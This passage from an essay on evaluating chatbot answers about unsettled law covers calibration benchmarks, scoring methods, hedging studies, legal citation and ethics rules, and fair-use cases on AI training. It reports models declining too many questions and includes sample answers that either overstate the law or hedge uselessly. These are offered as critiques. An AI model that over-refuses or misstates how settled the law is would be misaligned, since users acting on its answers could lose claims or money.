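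A model can also abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer almost half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined more often.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on law and five other subjects. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest share of right answers, at 39%, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and led in law, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the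 test.

Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis reports that, on a newer version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 answers up to 79% of questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. These results cover all six subjects, not just law, and they don't show how models handle unsettled law because the benchmark includes only questions with a single correct answer.

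Open legal questions complicate the incentive argument, in which "I don't know" counts as not answering. But "No court has settled this" is a claim about the law that can be true or false. A benchmark that accepts only "yes" or "no" would give that reply zero even when it is the most accurate one available, and the t/(1 − t) rule would treat it as an abstention. It would earn credit only if the test writers listed it as a correct answer.

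### The later decision as an answer key

Sometimes researchers can score a forecast without knowing how the case ends. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone of a given age and sex will die, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. Official life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

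No such table exists for lawsuits, because nobody can run the same case a thousand times. One substitute is to wait for a court to decide the question, then score the forecast against the result.

Suppose a court is 60% likely to rule for the tenant in a housing dispute. One model forecasts 95% and another forecasts 60%. Their expected Brier scores are:

- Forecast of 95%: 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.0015 + 0.361 = 0.3625
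- Forecast of 60%: 0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

The second forecast is better on average, but the court will rule only once:

| Ruling | Chance | Score of the 95% forecast | Score of the 60% forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For the tenant | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| For the landlord | 40% | 0.9025 | 0.36 |

The tenant is more likely to win, and in that case the overconfident model gets the better score. If the landlord wins, the 60% forecast scores better, but a 40% forecast would have scored better still, so the result doesn't prove that 60% was right. Neither ruling shows what the probability was beforehand.

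Using more cases makes the comparison more reliable. With 10 independent disputes of this kind, the overconfident model would come out ahead about 17% of the time, and with 20, about 5% of the time. But researchers would have to find 20 comparable open questions that courts went on to decide. Many disputes settle or end on a procedural point instead, so the questions that courts decide are an unrepresentative sample.

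The choice of court also matters. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, studied fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Seven-judge Chambers hear most cases, and a 17-judge Grand Chamber makes the final decision in a few. When no one takes a case to the Grand Chamber, how it would have ruled remains unknown. The researchers trained the same kind of model with different treatments of those cases and measured the correlation between its predictions and the rulings, where 0 is no better than chance.

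| Training cases | Correlation, 34 Grand Chamber cases | Correlation, 871 Chamber cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamber cases, with the Chamber's ruling as the right answer | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Grand Chamber cases only | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The Grand Chamber results varied widely between training runs, so they are weak evidence about which treatment is best. They do show that a model can look useful or useless depending on whose rulings are counted as correct.

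Even with plenty of decisions from the right court, a later ruling tests a model's prediction, not its statement of the law at the time it answered. For example, scoring answers against the June 2026 decision would penalize a model that correctly said in January 2026 that *Humphrey's Executor* was binding. On Hart's view, some rulings create the answer, so the model had no right answer to give beforehand.

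### The spread of opinion

Researchers can avoid the wait by asking experts. If 12 of 20 lawyers think the tenant should win, the target becomes 60%, and a model that gives 95% is 35 points too high. Judges' votes can serve the same purpose. Steging and Zbiegień tried several ways of using them, including averaging the seven votes in each Chamber case and keeping only the unanimous cases. The second method produces cleaner labels but discards the disputes that matter most here.

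But a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose each of the 20 lawyers thinks the tenant has a 60% chance of winning. All 20 will vote for the tenant, so the share is 100% even though every one of them has serious doubts. Asking each lawyer for a probability fixes this, but those probabilities need calibrating too, and for open questions there is again nothing to calibrate them against.

The result also depends on whom the researchers ask. Lawyers who usually represent tenants may read a statute differently from those who represent landlords. Even if the group is unbiased, 12 votes out of 20 are compatible with a true share between about 39% and 78%. The spread of opinion is better evidence of disagreement among informed people than of the exact odds.

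### Whether the answer recognizes that the question is open

In the third substitute, experts label each question open or settled as of a given date, and graders check whether the model's answer agrees with the label. This requires no forecast or future ruling. Experts can base the label for a circuit split on published decisions, so two lawyers who disagree about which circuit is right can still agree that the circuits conflict.

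Meta AI's answer about the Indian statute fails this test no matter how the Supreme Court of India eventually rules. A correct label for *Humphrey's Executor* in January 2026 would be "settled for now, under review", and neither of the other substitutes would produce it.

Like the test for denials of review, this one also needs settled questions, so that a model can't pass by calling everything open.

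The label "open" is crude, since it treats a question on which experts divide evenly the same as one where a single court has departed from a strong consensus. A model could correctly call both open and still badly mislead the user about the odds of each answer prevailing. Experts may also disagree about whether the label applies. If one appeals court rejects a rule that five others accept, some lawyers will call that a split and others will call the one court an outlier. A grader can't eliminate such borderline questions but can report them separately.

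Recognizing openness is still the best of the three standards for judging a description of current law, because it tests the model's actual claim. Later decisions are the right standard for explicit forecasts, provided there are many of them. Expert surveys are most useful for checking the labels and showing how divided opinion is.

### What rubric benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks grade long answers against a list of criteria, which could include whether the answer recognizes an open question. The largest public one for law is PRBench, which Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe in *PRBench*. It has 500 legal tasks, written by lawyers from their own practice. Each comes with 10 to 30 criteria, which carry weights from −10 for a serious fault to +10 for an essential point. An automated grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and agrees with experts about as well as they agree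 with each other. The score for an answer is:

Score = sum of the weights of the criteria it meets / sum of all positive weights

The benchmark's eight categories of legal criteria include "Handling Uncertainty", defined as dealing with "incomplete or ambiguous information" by stating assumptions, asking about the facts or explaining how the law applies to different facts. This is close to what *InsufficiencyBench* tests. The definition covers doubt about the user's situation but doesn't mention disagreement about the law.

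GPT-5 scored highest in this category when Akyürek and colleagues published their results, but Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, called the category a clear weak point for all five models it compared. The best overall legal score has since risen from 50% in November 2025 to 61% in December 2026, when Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale AI's leaderboard. The overall score combines all categories, so it doesn't show whether newer models handle uncertainty better.

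A similar rubric could test for open law directly. This invented one is for a user who asks whether they own the copyright in an image they made only by writing prompts, as of July 2026:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| States that courts have not settled how much a person must contribute | +10 |
| Reports the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone are not enough | +6 |
| Presents either side's position as settled law | −10 |

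An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 16/16 = 1. An answer that reports the Copyright Office's view as settled law scores (6 − 10)/16 = −0.25, even though it describes that view correctly. Graders can score both answers without knowing who will eventually win.

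## What an honest answer about unsettled law should say

A chatbot can mislead someone about unsettled law without making a false statement. Here are three true sentences about training AI models on copyrighted books: "A federal court ruled in 2025 that training on books is fair use. The company in that case agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but that was over pirated copies. The Justice Department also considers training fair use." Someone who read them in December 2026 would probably conclude that the question is settled. But the ruling came from one trial judge, it binds no other court, and a federal appeals court has since ruled against a company that trained a different kind of AI.

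### Why leaving out the status misleads

The case for stating how settled the law is rests on three premises:

1. The person who asks will act on the answer.
2. The right action depends on how settled the rule is, as well as on what the rule says.
3. Someone who hears nothing about a rule's status will assume that it is settled.

If all three are true, an answer that leaves out the status can lead someone to do the wrong thing, even if every sentence in it is correct.

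Some evidence supports the first premise. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) found that people who didn't know where legal advice came from were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's.

Some invented numbers show why the second premise matters. A start-up can license a set of books for $30,000. If it trains its model without a license and a court rules against it, it will lose $300,000. If the company cares only about its average cost, and a license removes the risk entirely, it should buy the license whenever the chance of losing in court is above:

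$30,000 / $300,000 = 10%

An answer that training "is fair use" implies that the chance of a court ruling otherwise is close to zero, so the company doesn't spend money guarding against that risk. An accurate account of the divided rulings doesn't supply a number, but it makes an estimate below 10% hard to defend.

The third premise comes from how conversation works. The philosopher H.P. Grice observed that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the conversation's purpose requires, so they take silence about a doubt to mean there is none. Courts reason similarly about fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court illustrated a half-truth with a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert.

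This premise would fail if people treated everything a chatbot told them about law as provisional, but they don't seem to treat chatbots that way in general. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

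An answer only needs to include whether the law is settled if that could change what the person does. If someone asks how long they have to appeal a federal judgment in favor of a private company, "30 days" is enough, because nobody disputes the rule.

### Do readers ignore hedges?

People can take expressions of doubt into account when they read an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

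Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. This matters for law because "The law is unsettled" is also impersonal. But the medical questions in the experiment had right answers, so "It's not clear" only warned people that the answer might be wrong, while "No appeals court has decided this" gives the reader a fact they can plan around.

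A stronger hedge isn't always better. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people play a word-guessing game with an AI adviser that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People trusted the adviser most, and played best, when it expressed medium uncertainty. Tao and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that people adjust their reliance to how confident a model appears. Neither experiment had people act on advice about unsettled law, so they show that hedges can work but not which legal wording works best.

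Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. When Tao and colleagues paid people to rate the confidence of hedged sentences, some gave 100 out of 100 to refusals to answer, which the instructions told them to rate 0. The researchers kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings after discarding those too far from the average of their most reliable raters. Some of the raters were probably careless, but chatbot users can be too. A statement like "two trial judges have ruled this way and no appeals court has" leaves less room for misreading than "probably".

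Where an answer states its doubt may also matter. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. They worry most about hard cases, where people who are unsure may rely on AI when it is more likely to fail. If they are right, a chatbot that opens with "Yes" and mentions the doubt four paragraphs later has already done much to anchor the reader to that answer. They suggest interfaces that display several responses side by side, which would at least show users when a model's answers conflict.

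### Specific hedges and blanket disclaimers

Another objection is that hedges protect the speaker more than the reader. This is often true of blanket disclaimers, which a chatbot can attach to any legal answer.

A specific hedge can be wrong, and a reader can check it. "As of December 5, 2026, no federal appeals court has decided whether training a text-generating model on books is fair use" is false if even one such decision exists. One way to tell a specific hedge from a general disclaimer is to ask whether the reader would act differently without it. Most people would do the same thing without the disclaimer, but a company that didn't see the hedge might skip a license it needs.

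People without legal training may have little use for a survey of the courts. They need a direct answer, usually about what to do next, and a chatbot can often give one even when the law is unsettled. A tenant who asks whether a new eviction rule is valid may get the most help from "Courts disagree, so go to your hearing and raise it there." Citations can follow for anyone who wants them.

### The parts of a good answer

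Marlean Ames's case provides a useful test. In November 2024, a straight worker in Columbus who had just lost a job to a gay colleague might have asked whether they had a discrimination claim, and whether they needed more evidence than a gay worker would. A good answer at that time would have been:

> As of November 2024, you need extra evidence in Ohio. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio requires workers from a majority group to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer discriminates against the majority, and trial judges there must follow that rule. Two other federal appeals courts have rejected it. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether the rule is valid and will probably do so by next summer. The rule isn't a reason to drop your claim. You generally have 300 days to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the pending Supreme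 Court case doesn't extend that deadline.

| Part of the answer | What the worker might do without it |
| --- | --- |
| The rule in force where the user is | Rely on a decision from Philadelphia that doesn't apply in Columbus |
| The court and the kind of decision behind it | Assume that a local judge is free to ignore the rule |
| Who disagrees | Assume that every court accepts the rule |
| What is pending | Give up a claim that the Supreme Court is about to make easier |
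| The date of the information | Rely on the answer in July 2025, after *Ames* had abolished the rule |
| The practical upshot | Wait for the Supreme Court and miss the deadline |

An answer that gave only the first part would have been accurate, but it would have persuaded some workers to abandon claims that the Supreme Court revived seven months later.

Nanda and colleagues' proposed output for contested treaties covers some of these parts. It sets out the competing obligations but omits the date and the practical upshot, which people outside the law probably need most.

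### Scales that lawyers already use

Tax lawyers have a graded vocabulary for doubt. A client who plans an unusual transaction may ask for an opinion letter on whether the tax treatment would survive a challenge, and the lawyer's choice of phrase shows how strong the position is. Lawyers commonly attach these rough probabilities to the phrases:

| Level of opinion | Chance that the position would succeed |
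| --- | --- |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% |
| Substantial authority | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Should | About 70% to 75% |
| Will | About 90% to 95% |

Only the 50% line comes from Treasury regulations. The other figures are conventions, and lawyers differ about them by several points.

The lower levels affect whether a taxpayer who turns out to owe more must also pay one common penalty. Substantial authority for the position is usually enough to avoid it. A taxpayer with only a reasonable basis must usually also have disclosed the position on the return. A chatbot could likewise say what its level of confidence justifies doing, for example, "This argument is strong enough to raise in court, but not to build a business on."

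Treasury's rules on substantial authority contain other ideas worth borrowing. Both sides of an unsettled question can have substantial authority under the rules. A controlling precedent from the taxpayer's own court of appeals is enough, so the answer can depend on where the taxpayer lives. The rules also forbid counting the chance that the government never audits the return. A chatbot that tells someone they are "probably fine" may be mixing the chance that their conduct is legal with the chance that nobody will sue, and those can be very different.

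Tax lawyers' terms for confidence would work poorly in a chatbot's answers. Few people outside tax law know that "should" is weaker than "will", so a chatbot would have to explain the scale or give the number. The scale also doesn't make the estimates accurate. Most tax positions never reach a court, so lawyers can't easily check whether their "should" opinions hold up 70% of the time. A poorly calibrated model using the same terms would only sound more precise.

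Citation signals grade something else, which is how closely a source supports a claim. Under *The Bluebook*, the main American citation guide, a citation with no signal means that the source directly states the claim. The most useful signals for open law are:

- ***See***: the source clearly supports the claim, but the reader has to take a step to get there.
- ***Cf.***: the source supports a different claim that is similar enough to help.
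- ***But see***: the source clearly supports the opposite claim.
- ***But cf.***: the source supports something similar to the opposite claim.

A model could express these distinctions in ordinary words, such as "The court decided exactly this" or "The court decided a related question the other way". Having to choose between those phrases would also make it harder for the model to cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support.

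Lawyers judge a source's authority by the rest of the citation, not by the signal. For example, a brief by the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, cites one of the 2025 rulings on AI training as "787 F. Supp. 3d 1007 (N.D. Cal. 2025)". "F. Supp." is a series that prints trial court opinions, and "N.D. Cal." is the federal trial court in San Francisco and nearby cities. Most people can't decode this, so a chatbot should write "a federal trial judge in California".

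### What lawyers owe to courts and clients

Professional rules treat some omissions as dishonest. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law to a court. It also requires them to disclose authority in the controlling jurisdiction that they know directly contradicts their client's position, if the other side hasn't mentioned it.

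These rules bind lawyers, not software, but the reason for them applies even more strongly to chatbots. A judge who hears a one-sided argument usually has an opposing lawyer to correct it, while someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has nobody to do that.

Rule 2.1, which requires lawyers to give clients candid advice, is a better standard for unsettled law than Rule 3.3. Rule 3.3 is too narrow because it covers only adverse authority that controls in the court hearing the case, and on an open question there may be none. A lawyer in California could comply with it without mentioning a contrary ruling from Philadelphia. A client deciding whether to take a risk needs to know about that ruling, because their own court may follow it.

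The American Bar Association applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers who use these tools in court cases must review the output before filing it and correct any errors, including misstatements of law, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments.

Courts have begun to add their own rules. On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit posted a rule requiring everyone who files there, including people without a lawyer, to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court may respond to violations by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, imposing costs or dismissing the appeal. A person who copies a chatbot's invented case into a brief could therefore lose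 the appeal.

A certificate of this kind is well suited to catching fake cases and altered quotations, but it may do less to catch errors about legal status. Someone could confirm that the Supreme Court's order in *Thaler* exists, quote it correctly, and still write that the Court had approved the human-authorship rule.

### A worked example: training on copyrighted books

US courts have not settled whether training a model on copyrighted books is fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. By December 2026, courts had reached different results in three main cases.

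In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a US$1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

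Two days after Alsup's ruling became public, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that because he found Meta's use highly transformative, the authors needed strong evidence of market harm, and they had none. Chhabria warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. The authors later asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

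The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled the other way on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos using thousands of headnotes (editors' short summaries of the legal points in a case) from Westlaw, a competing service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that using the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's AI was not generative, since it returned passages from existing opinions and didn't write new text.

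The reach of that decision is also unsettled. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, gives one side's view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Authors Alliance (2026) accuses the court of doing "a Disservice to Fair Use". Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

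The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The parties finished their own briefs later that month, and the court had yet to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

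A model that searches this topic will find many confident statements that are not law. The Justice Department told Stein on September 1 that training is fair use. That is only the government's position, although the law professor Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks the argument is mostly right. Parties on each side also describe the open question as settled. An Anthropic lawyer told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), that the *Bartz* ruling on training "remains the law today". The Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI, refers to the company's "illegal use of books".

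Even a judge's remarks may not decide anything. In a dispute over song lyrics, a California judge made two remarks about Anthropic's defense, neither of which was a ruling. She seemed open to the defense at one hearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, but called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later one, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

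### Three answers

Consider a small company that asks on December 5, 2026 whether it may train a text-generating model on copyrighted books. This answer overstates the law:

> Yes. Courts have ruled that training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. Anthropic had to pay $1.5 billion only because it used pirated copies, so you are safe if you buy the books.

"Courts have ruled" is accurate, since two trial judges have, but a reader could easily think it means the Supreme Court. The answer leaves out the Third Circuit's decision and the weak evidence behind Meta's win. "You are safe" doesn't follow from any court's decision, because another judge can disagree with Alsup about books a company bought. The warning about piracy is the only useful part of the answer.

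A chatbot can just as easily make the opposite overstatement. The headline of TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) says that such training "isn't fair use". A chatbot that repeated this would present a ruling about a direct competitor's search engine as a general ban.

This answer hedges too much:

> Fair use law is complex and evolving. Courts weigh several factors, and the outcome depends on your circumstances. This is not legal advice, so it's best to consult a qualified attorney.

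Every sentence in the answer is true, but each would also have been true ten years earlier. The answer names no court or date. It also obscures the warning the company most needs, that pirated copies have already cost one developer $1.5 billion.

A good answer can be almost as direct as the first one. The table numbers the good answer's sentences and lists what would make each one outdated.

| | Sentence | What would change it |
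| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | As of December 5, 2026, this is unsettled, because no federal appeals court has decided whether training a text-generating model on books is fair use. | An appeals court ruling on that question |
| 2 | Two trial judges in California ruled for AI companies in 2025, one of them because the authors had no evidence of harm to their market, but other judges don't have to follow them. | A reversal, or a ruling by another trial judge |
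| 3 | In September 2026, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania ruled against a company that had trained a search engine on a competitor's material, and it is unclear how far that decision reaches. | A rehearing, or a later case that applies or limits the decision |
| 4 | That company has asked for a rehearing, and a judge in New York is considering the question in lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. | A decision by either court |
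| 5 | Don't use pirated copies, because one of the California judges ruled against keeping a library of them, and the company settled for about $3,000 a book. | A higher court ruling that excuses such copying |
| 6 | Buying the books avoids that problem but doesn't guarantee that you can train on them, so get licenses if you couldn't afford to lose a lawsuit. | A binding ruling where someone could sue you |
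| 7 | Where is your company, and will the model's output compete with the books? | The user's reply |

The first sentence contains the answer, and the fifth and sixth contain the practical advice, so a user in a hurry could read only those three. The last sentence is a request for two facts that would make the answer more specific. The location affects which precedents apply, and competition was central to the Third Circuit's decision.

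A ruling from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, would change the first sentence most. If the court held that training on purchased books is fair use, that sentence would have to become "Training on books you bought is fair use in California and eight other western states, but the question is open in most of the country." The second and sixth sentences would also need rewording, because trial judges in those states would have to follow the decision. The third sentence would stay the same, since the Ninth Circuit can't overrule the Third Circuit.

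A ruling by Judge Stein would matter less, however much attention it attracted. The chatbot would have to add a third trial judge to the second sentence and remove half of the fourth, but the first sentence would still be true. If the Supreme Court declined to hear Ross's case, the chatbot would only need to update the fourth sentence.
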